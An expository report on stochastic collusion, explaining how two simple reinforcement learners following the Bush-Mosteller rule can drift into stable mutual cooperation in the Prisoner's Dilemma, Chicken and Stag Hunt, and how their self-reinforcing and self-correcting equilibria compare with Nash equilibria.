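# Stochastic collusion: how simple learners stumble into stable cooperation in social dilemmas

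## Social dilemmas, Nash equilibrium and learning from satisfaction

Stochastic collusion is a process in which agents reach lasting cooperation by luck, without planning or bargaining. Each agent repeats choices that turned out well and drops those that disappointed. If their moves happen to match enough times in a row, the agents can move from a pattern that hurts them all to one that satisfies them all, and then none has a reason to change. Flache and Macy (2006), in *Learning and Framing in Social Exchange*, trace the name to work that Macy published in 1991. In economics, "collusion" usually means rival firms acting together to keep prices up, but here the agents make no agreement and may not even know that they have a partner.

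The sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache developed the idea of stochastic collusion in computer simulations between 1989 and 2002. Luis Izquierdo, Segismundo Izquierdo and colleagues analysed it mathematically in 2007 and 2008. Economists have since asked whether pricing software that learns reaches high prices through the same sort of accident. All of this work draws on basic game theory and an old law from animal psychology.

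### Greed and fear

A social dilemma is a game in which all players do better if all cooperate than if all defect, yet each has some reason to defect. The smallest version has two players with two choices each, so a round can end in four ways. Each payoff has a customary letter:

- T (temptation) goes to a player who defects while the other cooperates.
- R (reward) goes to each player when both cooperate.
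- P (punishment) goes to each player when both defect.
- S (sucker) goes to a player who cooperates while the other defects.

Mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection, so R is larger than P. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) uses a slightly stronger condition, that both T and R are larger than both P and S. A player is therefore better off facing a cooperator, whatever she does herself.

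A player can have two reasons to defect, greed and fear. Greed is present when T exceeds R, so that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. Fear is present when P exceeds S, so that a player who expects the other to defect is better off defecting too. Chicken has greed without fear (T > R > S > P), Stag Hunt has fear without greed (R > T > P > S), and the Prisoner's Dilemma has both (T > R > P > S).

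Flache and Macy illustrate the three games with a work team that can earn a bonus. In Stag Hunt, the team gets the bonus only if every member works hard. Each member is glad to work as long as the others do, and the only worry is that someone will slack and waste everyone's effort. In Chicken, the team gets the bonus as long as some members work hard. Each member would prefer to leave the work to others, but will work if the team is about to lose the bonus. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one person's effort improves the chance of the bonus too little to be worth it, whatever the others do. Even so, every member would rather work and receive the bonus than see it lost because nobody worked.

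### What Nash equilibrium predicts for a single round

The standard prediction in game theory is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In a two-player game, an outcome is an equilibrium if neither player could have done better by choosing differently, given the other's choice.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0, a player who defects gets 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other player defects. Defecting is better in both cases, so the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. Each player then gets 1, although both would get 3 if they cooperated.

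In Chicken the two lowest payoffs change places, for example T=4, R=3, S=1 and P=0. The best reply to a cooperator is then to defect, and the best reply to a defector is to cooperate. This gives two equilibria in which one player cooperates and the other defects. In a third, mixed equilibrium, each player chooses at random with fixed odds. With these numbers each player cooperates half the time, and neither gains by shifting because cooperating and defecting both give an average payoff of 2. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* notes that a theorist needs a further criterion to choose among these three equilibria. A common one, borrowed from evolutionary biology, selects the mixed equilibrium.

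Stag Hunt with R=4, T=3, P=1 and S=0 reverses the pattern, because the best reply is to match the other player. *Deterministic dynamics of distributional multi-agent reinforcement learning* points out that mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. The players' difficulty is coordinating on the better one. There is also a mixed equilibrium, again at even odds. In a single round of Chicken or the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, mutual cooperation is never an equilibrium, because each player could do better by defecting.

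A more cautious player might ignore the other's motives and consider only the payoffs she can guarantee whatever the other does. The highest of these is her maximin. In all three games, she does worse if the other player defects, whichever action she chooses, so her maximin is the larger of P and S, her two possible payoffs against a defector. This is P in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Stag Hunt, which she guarantees by defecting, and S in Chicken, which she guarantees by cooperating.

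| Game | Payoff order | Example (T, R, P, S) | Reason to defect | Nash equilibria without randomising | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | 4, 3, 1, 0 | Greed and fear | Both defect | P = 1 |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 4, 3, 0, 1 | Greed | One cooperates, the other defects (either way round) | S = 1 |
| Stag Hunt | R > T > P > S | 3, 4, 1, 0 | Fear | Both cooperate; both defect | P = 1 |

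### Why repetition leaves the prediction open

Most real social dilemmas are repeated. Neighbours, business partners and competing shops meet again, so each player can threaten to retaliate later if the other defects now.

Whether players can sustain cooperation in a repeated game depends on how much they care about later rounds. Let the discount factor d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the present one. Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above adopt the strategy "cooperate until someone defects, then defect forever". A player who keeps to it gets 3 in every round, while one who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every round after that, which is worth the same as a steady payoff of 4(1-d) + d, or 4 - 3d. Defecting is unprofitable as long as 3 is at least 4 - 3d, which means d is at least one third. So even fairly impatient players can sustain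 cooperation as a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

The players can sustain other patterns in the same way. Defecting in every round remains an equilibrium, because neither player gains by cooperating with someone who always defects. The players could also take turns, with one cooperating while the other defects, for an average of about 2 each. The threat of permanent defection sustains this arrangement too once d reaches one third. Sufficiently patient players could even sustain an unequal arrangement in which one always cooperates and the other defects every third round. The second player then averages about 3.3 and the first about 2, which the first accepts because permanent defection would yield only 1.

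The general result is called the folk theorem because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information* (Fudenberg and Maskin, 1986) states that any feasible set of average payoffs that gives every player more than a certain floor can arise in a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game, provided the players discount the future little enough. The floor is the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player, which in the three games here equals the maximin. The proof generalises the example. Everyone follows an agreed pattern of play, and if one player departs from it, the others hold that player to the floor from then on. For patient players, the loss outweighs any momentary gain.

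Fudenberg and Maskin proved that, for two players, excluding equilibria that rest on threats nobody would want to carry out does not shorten the list. Punishing a defector for ever can be such a threat, because it can hurt the punisher as well. But the players can sustain the same patterns if both punish for a limited number of rounds and then return to the pattern, with a fresh punishment for anyone who shirks the punishing.

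A known last round has a much more drastic effect. In the final round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, there are no later rounds to influence, so both players defect. The second-to-last round then can't influence what follows either, so both defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that permanent defection is the only equilibrium with a fixed finite horizon, although experience and experiments both suggest that cooperation is frequent in long but finite games. One proposed remedy assumes that each player slightly doubts that the other is entirely rational. This restores cooperation, but Fudenberg and Maskin could recover the whole range of equilibria from the infinite game by choosing a suitable kind of irrationality, however small its probability.

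In repeated play, Nash equilibrium describes patterns of behaviour that would persist if players were already in them. Permanent defection and permanent cooperation both qualify, and the concept does not explain how two players reach one pattern rather than another. Predicting which will occur requires a description of how the players change their behaviour over time.

### Looking back instead of ahead

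In the reasoning above, players foresee the consequences of each choice, including the other player's reaction, and expect the other player to do the same. Flache and Macy report a long line of criticism that this overrates people's ability and willingness to calculate. One alternative is an evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population and poor ones die out. This explains change across a population over generations, but selection among strategies is a doubtful model of how individuals change their own behaviour, as when two business partners fall out and make up within a month.

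The psychologist Edward Thorndike studied how animals learn by trial and error, for instance how a cat shut in a box learns to open the door. He summarized his findings as the law of effect in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911). An animal becomes more likely to repeat a response in the same situation if satisfaction closely follows it, and less likely if discomfort does. The stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change.

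Thorndike defined satisfaction in terms of behaviour. A satisfying state is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or keep; an annoying state is one that it commonly avoids and abandons. What satisfies an animal need not be good for it, and Thorndike's examples of potent satisfiers in man include drunkenness and overeating. The delay between an act and the resulting satisfaction also affects learning. If turning a button opened the door after one second, a cat would soon form the habit, but if the door took five hundred seconds to open, the cat would almost certainly never form it.

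Learners need little understanding to follow the law, as the importance of timing shows. Flache and Macy contrast the law with rational choice on several points, and the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0 illustrates each one.

Learners rely on associations between actions and results instead of causal knowledge. A learner who defects and receives 4 becomes more inclined to defect because the good result came with defection, even though the payoff depended on the other player's cooperation and the other player may stop cooperating as a result. Learners can pick up a habit just as easily from pure coincidence.

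In learning models, reward and punishment take the place of utility. A learner compares each payoff with a standard called the aspiration level, A. Payoffs above A are satisfying, and payoffs below it are disappointing. Adding 10 to every payoff would not affect a rational player, who only compares payoffs with each other, but it could change how a learner behaves. If her aspiration level stayed the same, even being cheated might count as a success.

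Lastly, the learner "satisfices", James March and Herbert Simon's word for settling for something good enough, whereas a rational player searches for the best option. With an aspiration level of 2, a learner who gets 3 from mutual cooperation is satisfied and becomes more likely to cooperate again, although defecting would have brought 4. Flache and Macy add a less familiar counterpart, "dissatisficing", in which a disappointed learner moves away from her last choice even when the alternative is worse. After mutual defection she receives a disappointing 1 and becomes more likely to cooperate, even though cooperating in that round would have brought 0.

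Izquierdo and colleagues consider the law of effect most plausible for animals with limited reasoning and for people who know only the payoffs they receive and may not realise they are in a game. Simple learning models have predicted behaviour in many laboratory games, but for some time they did badly on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Most of them predicted defection, while many human subjects learned to cooperate. In 2001 the economists Ido Erev and Alvin Roth attributed this failure to modellers letting the learners reinforce only single moves, whereas people may also learn whole strategies such as tit for tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. More recent work has returned to learners that reinforce single moves and have an aspiration level. *Reinforcement Learning Explains Conditional Cooperation and Its Moody Cousin*, published in 2016, simulates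 such learners on a grid, each playing a Prisoner's Dilemma against four neighbours for 25 rounds, to explain why people cooperate more when those around them have cooperated. The law of effect is therefore a serious candidate for explaining part of human behaviour in these games, though hardly all of it.

### The Bush-Mosteller rule

Working out how two such learners affect each other requires a mathematical form of the law, which Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller supplied in the 1950s. *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning* (Bush and Mosteller, 1953) applied their model to dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, rats running a simple maze for a reward, and people learning words or choosing between two options. Macy and Flache adapted the model to social dilemmas, and Izquierdo and colleagues set out their version in full.

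Each player cooperates with its own probability and otherwise defects. In every round, both players choose, receive their payoffs and then adjust in two steps.

The first step turns the payoff into a stimulus, s, which measures how satisfying it was:

s = (payoff - A) / (largest absolute gap between any of the four payoffs and A)

The division keeps s between -1 and 1. A positive stimulus means satisfaction and a negative one disappointment.

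The second step changes p, the probability of the action the player has just taken. The learning rate l, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single outcome can move it:

If s is 0 or more: new p = p + (1 - p) × l × s

If s is negative: new p = p + p × l × s

The probability of the other action is 1 − p. After a success, p rises by a fraction of its distance from 1. After a disappointment, s is negative and p falls by a fraction of its current value. p therefore always stays between 0 and 1. When s is 0, p does not change. This differs slightly from Thorndike, who also proposed a law of exercise, by which repetition alone strengthens a habit.

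The formulas use only a learner's own last choice, her own payoff and a fixed maximum for the gap between payoff and aspiration. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator who receives a payoff of 0 could infer that her partner defected, but the rule doesn't use that inference. She holds no grudge, makes no threats and doesn't predict what her partner will do next. The players influence each other only through their payoffs.

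The baseline game for the rest of this report is the Prisoner's Dilemma with T=4, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and with both aspiration levels at 2. These payoffs differ from the aspiration level by 2, 1, −1 and −2, respectively. Dividing each difference by the largest gap, 2, gives the four stimuli. The last column of the table shows how each outcome affects a player who starts with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and has a learning rate of 0.5.

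| Own choice | Other's choice | Payoff | Stimulus | New probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | Cooperate | T = 4 | (4 - 2) / 2 = +1 | 0.25 |
| Cooperate | Cooperate | R = 3 | (3 - 2) / 2 = +0.5 | 0.625 |
| Defect | Defect | P = 1 | (1 - 2) / 2 = -0.5 | 0.625 |
| Cooperate | Defect | S = 0 | (0 - 2) / 2 = -1 | 0.25 |

The third row is the easiest to misread. The player has defected, so the rule updates her probability of defecting, which falls from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 × (-0.5) = 0.375. Her probability of cooperating therefore rises to 0.625, the same value as after mutual cooperation.

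The size of a step also depends on the player's current probability of cooperating. At the same learning rate, a probability of 0.9 rises only to 0.925 after mutual cooperation, but drops to 0.45 if the player cooperates and her partner defects.

Matching moves push both players towards cooperation, and mismatched moves push both away from it, but by different amounts. If both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, all four outcomes are equally likely, and the average probability after one round is about 0.44. On average, these learners drift away from cooperation and need a run of luck to reach it.

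## How two learners stumble into cooperation, 1965 to 1991

Macy's simulations built on *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1965), in which the mathematical psychologist Anatol Rapoport and his colleague Albert Chammah studied pairs of people who played the game repeatedly. On average, cooperation first declined, as if early attempts had ended in disappointment, then rose again if play went on long enough. But few pairs followed this pattern. Most locked into either mutual cooperation or mutual defection.

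### Mutual cooperation as a state with no exit

Rapoport and Chammah modelled the game as a Markov chain, a system that moves by chance among a set of states, with odds that depend only on its present state. Psychologists were familiar with the tool. Atkinson and Suppes, in *Applications of a Markov Model to Two-Person Noncooperative Games*, used a Markov model of learning to predict how two people would behave in a game. In the simplest chain for the Prisoner's Dilemma, the states are the four possible outcomes of a round, and each player has four probabilities of cooperating in the next one. Rapoport and Chammah gave them names:

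- trustworthiness, after mutual cooperation
- forgiveness, after cooperating with a defector
- repentance, after defecting on a cooperator
- trust, after mutual defection.

If trustworthiness is 1 for both players, mutual cooperation is an absorbing state, which the chain can enter but never leave. How soon the players reach it depends on the other three probabilities. Suppose trust is 0.4 and forgiveness and repentance are both 0.2. After a round of mutual defection, both players cooperate with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, both defect again with probability 0.36, and exactly one defects with probability 0.48. After a one-sided round, the chance that both cooperate next is only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. The average wait for mutual cooperation is about 9 rounds from mutual defection and 10 from a one-sided round.

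The players in this example end up cooperating because mutual cooperation is the only state they can't leave, though neither is trying to bring it about. If trust were 0, mutual defection would be absorbing too, and some pairs would get stuck there instead, much as real pairs did.

Rapoport and Chammah also described an extreme player, whom they called the "simpleton", who repeats a choice after receiving T or R and switches after receiving P or S. Two simpletons settle into cooperation within two rounds from any starting point. If both defect, both switch, and they cooperate from the next round on. If only one defects, the cooperator switches and the defector doesn't, so both defect in the next round and cooperate from the round after that.

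Players in a chain with fixed probabilities do not learn, however. A player whose partner has cheated ten times forgives as readily as one whose partner has cheated once. Rapoport and Chammah also applied the Bush-Mosteller rule, in which every outcome changes the probabilities. According to Flache and Macy, this is the version Macy took up. The state of the game is then the pair of current probabilities, one for each player, rather than the last outcome. The absorbing state is where both players are certain to cooperate, and learners can get arbitrarily close to it.

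### Macy's learners

Macy (1989), in *Walking out of Social Traps*, objected that existing explanations of reciprocity all relied on optimisation, either by rational players or by evolution. He proposed treating reciprocity as operant conditioning, in which reward and punishment shape behaviour. With a stochastic learning model, he showed that players "with no grasp of the structure of their relationship" could escape a social trap, such as mutual defection, through a random walk (a series of chance steps).

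In the baseline game, a player is satisfied whenever her partner cooperates and disappointed whenever her partner defects, so each player unintentionally trains the other. But the training is crude, because a player who cooperates rewards whatever her partner has just done. She rewards defection twice as strongly as cooperation (a stimulus of 1 instead of 0.5).

When a learner's partner always cooperates, both of her choices satisfy her, so whichever one she happens to make early tends to become a habit. A player who understood the situation and cared only about her own payoff would defect every time. Experimenters have seen people split into cooperators and defectors against a programmed partner that always cooperated, just as pairs of people did when they played each other. The learning rule could explain this split, but so could a mixture of selfish and considerate people.

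Macy's second article on the subject, *Learning to Cooperate*, appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 1991 and named the process stochastic collusion. In Flache and Macy's account, it showed how agents who seek rewards and avoid penalties can escape mutual defection through a random sequence of bilateral outcomes, rounds in which both players cooperate or both defect. The escape depends on the rounds of mutual defection too.

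### Why mutual defection helps and one-sided defection hurts

Take two learners in the baseline game who each cooperate with a probability of only 0.2 and have a learning rate of 0.5.

1. They will probably both defect (the chance is 64%). This disappoints both of them, and their probabilities of cooperating rise to 0.4.
2. Now that both are more willing to cooperate, it is more likely that only one of them will. The chance of a one-sided defection has risen from 32% to 48%.
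3. If one player does defect alone, the cooperator is disappointed with cooperating and the defector is pleased with defecting. Both probabilities fall back to 0.2, exactly where they started.
4. If the moves match instead, both probabilities rise to 0.55. Matching moves are then more likely to be mutual cooperation than mutual defection.

So these learners never settle into mutual defection. They repeatedly leave it and return, because when they become more willing to cooperate, usually one cooperates first while the other still defects. Some of Rapoport and Chammah's pairs, unlike the model's learners, did settle into defecting. A learner would do the same only if mutual defection satisfied her, and with an aspiration level of 2 it doesn't.

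Under the learning rule in the baseline game, mutual cooperation raises each player's probability of cooperating by l/2 of its distance from 1, and mutual defection lowers each player's probability of defecting by l/2 of its current value. Since the distance from 1 is the probability of defecting, both outcomes multiply that probability by (1 − l/2).

A unilateral outcome, in which only one player defects, multiplies each player's probability of cooperating by (1 − l). The cooperator's probability of cooperating falls by a fraction l of its current value. The defector's probability of defecting rises by l times its distance from 1, and because that distance is her probability of cooperating, she also becomes less likely to cooperate by a fraction l.

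Since both players undergo the same change in every round, players who start with equal probabilities keep them equal, and players who start apart grow closer. With a learning rate of 0.5, the gap between their probabilities shrinks by a quarter after each bilateral outcome and by half after each unilateral one, so a pair that starts at 0.9 and 0.3 is less than 0.15 apart after five rounds. This result depends on the payoffs lying evenly around the aspiration level, with T as far above it as S is below, and R as far above it as P is below, because otherwise the cheater and the cheated would move by different amounts.

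A single number, p, then describes two equal learners. It rises when their moves match, which has probability p² + (1 − p)², and falls when their moves differ, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The next table gives the odds at several values of p.

| Each player's probability of cooperating | Both cooperate | Both defect | Only one defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4% | 64% | 32% |
| 0.4 | 16% | 36% | 48% |
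| 0.5 | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 0.625 | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| 0.719 | 52% | 8% | 40% |
| 0.789 | 62% | 4% | 33% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 1% | 18% |

The risk of one-sided defection is highest when each player has a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and any pair climbing from low cooperation has to get past that point. Below 0.5, each match in the players' choices moves them towards it and so makes the next match less likely. Once they are above 0.5, each match makes the next more likely, and most matches are mutual cooperation, so a lucky run can sustain itself.

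### A run and its end

Suppose both players start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating and a learning rate of 0.5. A round in which they make the same choice then multiplies each player's probability of defecting by 0.75, and a round in which only one cooperates multiplies each player's probability of cooperating by 0.5. The first four rounds might go as follows.

| Round | Outcome | Calculation | New probability of cooperating |
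|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both defect | 1 − 0.5 × 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 2 | Both cooperate | 1 − 0.375 × 0.75 | 0.719 |
| 3 | Both cooperate | 1 − 0.281 × 0.75 | 0.789 |
| 4 | Only one defects | 0.789 × 0.5 | 0.395 |

Three matches in a row brought the players most of the way to 0.8, and a single mismatch, no matter which player defected, left them below their starting point. They now need four matches in a row to get back above 0.789, and the chance that the next four rounds all match is about 9%.

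A run is most likely to end in its early rounds. Only about 3% of pairs who start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating will match in every round. But after ten matches in a row, each partner cooperates with probability 0.97, and the chance that the run never ends is about 80%. If a run does end, both partners' probabilities fall to 0.5 or lower. Disappointment with mutual defection then raises them back towards the middle, and another run can begin.

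Izquierdo and colleagues calculate that the average drift in this game moves each player's probability of cooperating towards about 0.37. Pairs escape when their actual moves differ from the average for long enough.

Flache and Macy plot one such escape over 100 rounds, in which both players learn quickly and start with a 0.5 probability of cooperating. That probability then fluctuates at a low level for a long time. One-sided defections are still quite frequent between rounds 20 and 60, but the pair later reach stable cooperation.

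### Collusion without an agreement

When firms collude by agreement, their managers might meet, fix a price and threaten anyone who undercuts it. Macy's learners reach a similar position without any agreement, signal or threat. Both keep making a choice that benefits them jointly, although either could gain by breaking away.

After a one-sided defection, both players become less likely to cooperate, because the cheater received a high payoff for defecting and the cheated player a low one for cooperating. The cheated player's response may look like retaliation, but threats don't influence these learners, who respond only to past payoffs and don't consider future losses. A learner who cooperates with a probability of 0.9 will do so in the final round too, even if she has been told it is the last. She doesn't reason backward from that round, as rational players do when they decide to defect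 throughout a finite game.

Unlike the model, the sociologist Siegwart Lindenberg's framing theory explains lasting cooperation partly through signals. In his theory, people in a relationship keep a norm of solidarity in the background while they pursue their own gain. Someone who fails to return a favour needs to signal that she meant no harm, for instance by cooperating unconditionally for a while. Otherwise the norm weakens, and after too many violations the relationship sours for good. The model's learners can recover from a long bad spell without such signals, because disappointment with mutual defection pushes both to try something else.

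The evidence on recovery is mixed. Flache and Macy concede that lasting decline seems to fit the results of social dilemma experiments better than the steady recovery in their basic model. Cooperation in these experiments usually starts fairly high and then falls. But Rapoport and Chammah's players cooperated more again if they played long enough, as the learning model predicts. Perhaps some of the experiments ended before cooperation could recover, though the pairs who locked into mutual defection are a problem for any theory in which everyone recovers.

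Experiments suggest that people, too, can learn to cooperate without any model of the other player, at least in an easier game. In *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, Colman, Pulford and colleagues studied games in which a player's payoff depends only on what the others do. In the two-player version, each player has one choice that rewards the other player and one that punishes her, but doesn't know this. Players still learned to cooperate, though slowly, over 200 rounds.

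The simpleton's rule of repeating after success and switching after failure would solve this game within two rounds, by the same steps as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players punish each other, both switch. If only one punishes, the other switches to punishing too, and then both switch. People were much slower, which suggests a more gradual kind of learning. The game is also easier than a social dilemma because a player's choice doesn't affect her own payoff, so she gains nothing by defecting. Colman and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that cooperation can arise without awareness, but weaker evidence that it can arise when players could gain by defecting.

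The subtitle of Macy's 1991 article mentions two kinds of collusion, "stochastic" and "tacit". Tacit collusion is an old term in economics. Green, Marshall and Marx (2013), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopoly*, give examples of markets in which firms can earn collusive profits without communicating. Stochastic collusion needs no communication either, but the two differ in what keeps the players cooperating. In the usual account of tacit collusion, a firm understands its situation and keeps its price high because it expects its rivals to do the same, and to cut their prices if it cheats.

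Two players in the baseline game who both cooperate and receive 3 could be tacit colluders or learners, and their moves alone might not show which. One way to tell would be to let a player know that her partner can no longer retaliate. A tacit colluder who cares only about her own payoff would then defect and take 4, because only the fear of retaliation had stopped her. A learner would keep cooperating, since 3 is still more than the 2 she aspires to. Tacit colluders can also cooperate from the first round if each expects the other to, whereas learners who start at even odds have to wait until their moves happen to match for long enough.

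## Self-reinforcing equilibrium compared with Nash equilibrium

Two learners who both cooperate out of settled habit are in a kind of equilibrium, since neither changes what she does. In 2002 Macy and Flache called this a self-reinforcing equilibrium. It isn't a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game, because either learner could gain by defecting. Before reaching it, learners may spend a long time in what they called a self-correcting equilibrium, where cooperation is low and fluctuates.

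### Where learning stops

Macy and Flache never precisely defined "self-reinforcing equilibrium". Izquierdo and colleagues found that they used it for a state of the players' probabilities, for an outcome that satisfies both players, and for an endless run of such outcomes. These meanings differ even in a simple case, where two players in the baseline game have a learning rate of 0.5 and each cooperates with probability 0.9. The chance that both cooperate in the next round, which is the outcome that satisfies them both, is 81%, but the chance that they both cooperate in every round from now on is about 44%. They can't reach the state of certain cooperation in any finite number of rounds, because each success closes only part of the remaining distance.

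Izquierdo and colleagues define a self-reinforcing equilibrium as an absorbing state in which both players receive a positive stimulus. Both players must be certain of their choices, since a player who still mixes will change her probabilities after the next round, assuming no payoff exactly equals the aspiration level. A player who is certain of her choice stays certain as long as the result satisfies her, but a single disappointing result lowers the probability of that choice below 1, and the pair leaves the state.

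Each outcome that gives both players more than their aspiration levels corresponds to one self-reinforcing equilibrium, so counting these outcomes gives the number of equilibria. The baseline game has one, mutual cooperation, because in every other outcome at least one player gets 1 or 0, below the aspiration level of 2.

### Where learning balances

Flache and Macy defined a self-correcting equilibrium as a point where the expected change in the players' probabilities is zero and both reward and punishment are possible. Here "reward" means any positive stimulus and "punishment" any negative one, not the payoffs R and P. The expected change is the average of the changes the four outcomes would cause, weighted by each outcome's probability.

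When both players in the baseline game cooperate with probability p, matching moves raise p by (l/2)(1 − p) and differing moves lower it by lp. Weighting each change by its probability gives:

expected change = [p² + (1 − p)²] × (l/2)(1 − p) − 2p(1 − p) × lp

= (l/2)(1 − p)(1 − 2p − 2p²)

This is zero at p = 1, the self-reinforcing equilibrium, and where 2p² + 2p − 1 = 0, whose only positive solution is p = (√3 − 1)/2, or about 0.366. The learning rate multiplies the whole expression, so it affects how fast the players move but not where they balance. There is no balance point at which the two players differ, because in this game every round narrows the gap between them.

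At 0.366 the players' moves match about 54% of the time, but each match moves the players a slightly shorter distance than a mismatch does. The average payoff is about 1.73, above the 1 they would get from constant defection but below their aspiration level. Every round still pushes both players up or down.

The formula also gives a negative expected change for every p between 0.366 and 1. With a learning rate of 0.5, a pair at p = 0.9 has an 82% chance of rising to 0.925 and an 18% chance of falling to 0.45, an average fall of 0.06. The average drift alone is therefore a poor guide to where a particular pair will end up, because it can be negative even when the pair will most likely move towards mutual cooperation.

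### A balance point that learners leave

A zero expected change doesn't guarantee that players who stray a little will come back. Izquierdo and colleagues illustrate this with the Stag Hunt in which R=4, T=3, P=1 and S=0, with both players' aspiration levels at 0.5. Only S falls below this level. Each stimulus is the payoff minus the aspiration level, divided by the largest such gap, 3.5, so the stimuli are 1 for R, 5/7 for T, 1/7 for P and −1/7 for S.

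If both players cooperate with probability 0.5, the four outcomes are equally likely and change a player's probability of cooperating as follows:

| Own choice | Other's choice | Change in probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | + l/2 |
| Cooperate | Defect | − l/14 |
| Defect | Cooperate | − 5l/14 |
| Defect | Defect | − l/14 |

The three falls add up to l/2 and cancel the rise. Satisfaction and disappointment are both possible, so the point (0.5, 0.5) meets Flache and Macy's definition.

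But the players don't tend to return to it. For two equal learners, the expected change in this game is lp(1 − p)(2p − 1)/7, which is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below. So if chance makes both players a little more or less cooperative, the average drift moves them further in the same direction. The drift brings them back only when one player moves up and the other moves down by the same amount. A point that players move towards from some directions and away from in others is called a saddle.

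Izquierdo and colleagues therefore tightened the definition. They assume that players follow the expected change in continuous time instead of in rounds, which gives a differential equation. A self-correcting equilibrium is an asymptotically stable point of that equation, meaning that all paths that start close enough to it stay close and converge to it. The balance point at 0.366 in the baseline game meets this definition, but (0.5, 0.5) in the Stag Hunt does not.

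As a side effect, a state can now be both self-reinforcing and self-correcting, which was impossible when the definition of self-correcting required some chance of punishment. In this Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are each both, because the average drift near each state leads towards it. In the baseline game, mutual cooperation is only self-reinforcing.

### The three games compared

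The test for a Nash equilibrium compares each player's payoff with what she would have got by choosing differently, while the test for a self-reinforcing equilibrium compares it with her aspiration level. An outcome can therefore pass one test and fail the other. In the baseline game, mutual cooperation is self-reinforcing but not a Nash equilibrium, and the reverse is true of mutual defection.

The self-correcting equilibrium of the baseline game isn't a set of best replies either. Against a partner who cooperates with probability 0.366, a player who always defects gets about 2.10 a round, while one who also cooperates with that probability gets 1.73.

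The next table lists the outcomes that are stable under each concept for the same example payoffs as before. In all three games, the maximin is 1 and the lowest payoff is 0. Both players have the same aspiration level, A.

| Game | One-shot Nash outcomes (without randomising) | Self-reinforcing if A is between 0 and maximin | Self-reinforcing if A is between maximin and R | Self-reinforcing if A is above R |
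|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate; both defect | Both cooperate | None |
| Chicken | Only one defects (either way round) | Both cooperate; only one defects (either way round) | Both cooperate | None |
| Stag Hunt | Both cooperate; both defect | Both cooperate; both defect | Both cooperate | None |

If A is below 0, every outcome satisfies everyone and all four are self-reinforcing in each game.

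When aspirations are below the maximin, every Nash outcome in the table is also self-reinforcing, because a player in a Nash equilibrium always gets at least her maximin. Otherwise, she would gain by switching to the choice that guarantees it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, the learners can also settle on mutual cooperation, which is not a Nash equilibrium of either one-shot game.

When aspirations lie between the maximin and R, mutual cooperation is the only self-reinforcing outcome in all three games, and Izquierdo and colleagues proved that learners eventually converge on it. In the Stag Hunt, it is the better of two Nash equilibria. Neither of the Nash equilibria listed for Chicken is self-reinforcing. A player who cooperates with a defector in that game gets 1, the most she can get against that opponent, but this is below her aspiration, so she becomes more likely to defect.

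With these payoffs and an aspiration level of 2, both Chicken and the Stag Hunt have a self-correcting equilibrium at (0.5, 0.5), which is also their mixed Nash equilibrium. They coincide because, at 0.5, a given amount of satisfaction changes a player's probability of cooperating by as much as the same amount of disappointment. The expected change is therefore zero exactly when cooperating and defecting have the same average payoff, which is also the condition for a mixed Nash equilibrium. With payoffs that put the mixed Nash equilibrium elsewhere, the two equilibria usually differ.

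Whether learners stay near a Nash equilibrium depends on their aspiration level. In the Stag Hunt, (0.5, 0.5) is a Nash equilibrium at every aspiration level, but learners who aspire to 2 tend to return to it, while those who aspire to 0.5 leave.

*Rational and Adaptive Playing* compares perfect strategic rationality with a simple reinforcement rule across all two-player, two-choice Prisoner's Dilemmas, not just the one with these payoffs, and finds that it matters which of the two a modeller assumes. A modeller therefore can't safely substitute simple learners for sophisticated players.

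### Cooperation with and without threats

A fairer comparison might be with the repeated game, where mutual cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium. The political scientist Robert Axelrod wrote of the "shadow of the future", which *Adaptive Strategy Wins Prisoner's Dilemma* (2002) explains as the fear of retaliation.

With the baseline payoffs, the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation if the discount factor d is at least one third. For learners, mutual cooperation is self-reinforcing if the aspiration level is below 3. Neither condition depends on the parameter in the other.

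If T rises from 4 to 10, cheating once becomes much more attractive, and the threat deters it only if d is at least 7/9. Mutual cooperation remains self-reinforcing for learners, who never consider the 10 they could have had. But they would find it harder to reach, because the rule divides every stimulus by the largest gap. The stimulus from mutual cooperation therefore drops from 0.5 to 0.125, while a lone defector's stimulus stays at the maximum of 1.

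If T returns to 4 and P rises from 1 to 2.5, permanent defection becomes a milder punishment, so the threat deters defection only if d is at least two thirds. For learners with an aspiration level of 2, the payoff from mutual defection is now above that level, so mutual defection becomes a second self-reinforcing equilibrium in which they can get stuck.

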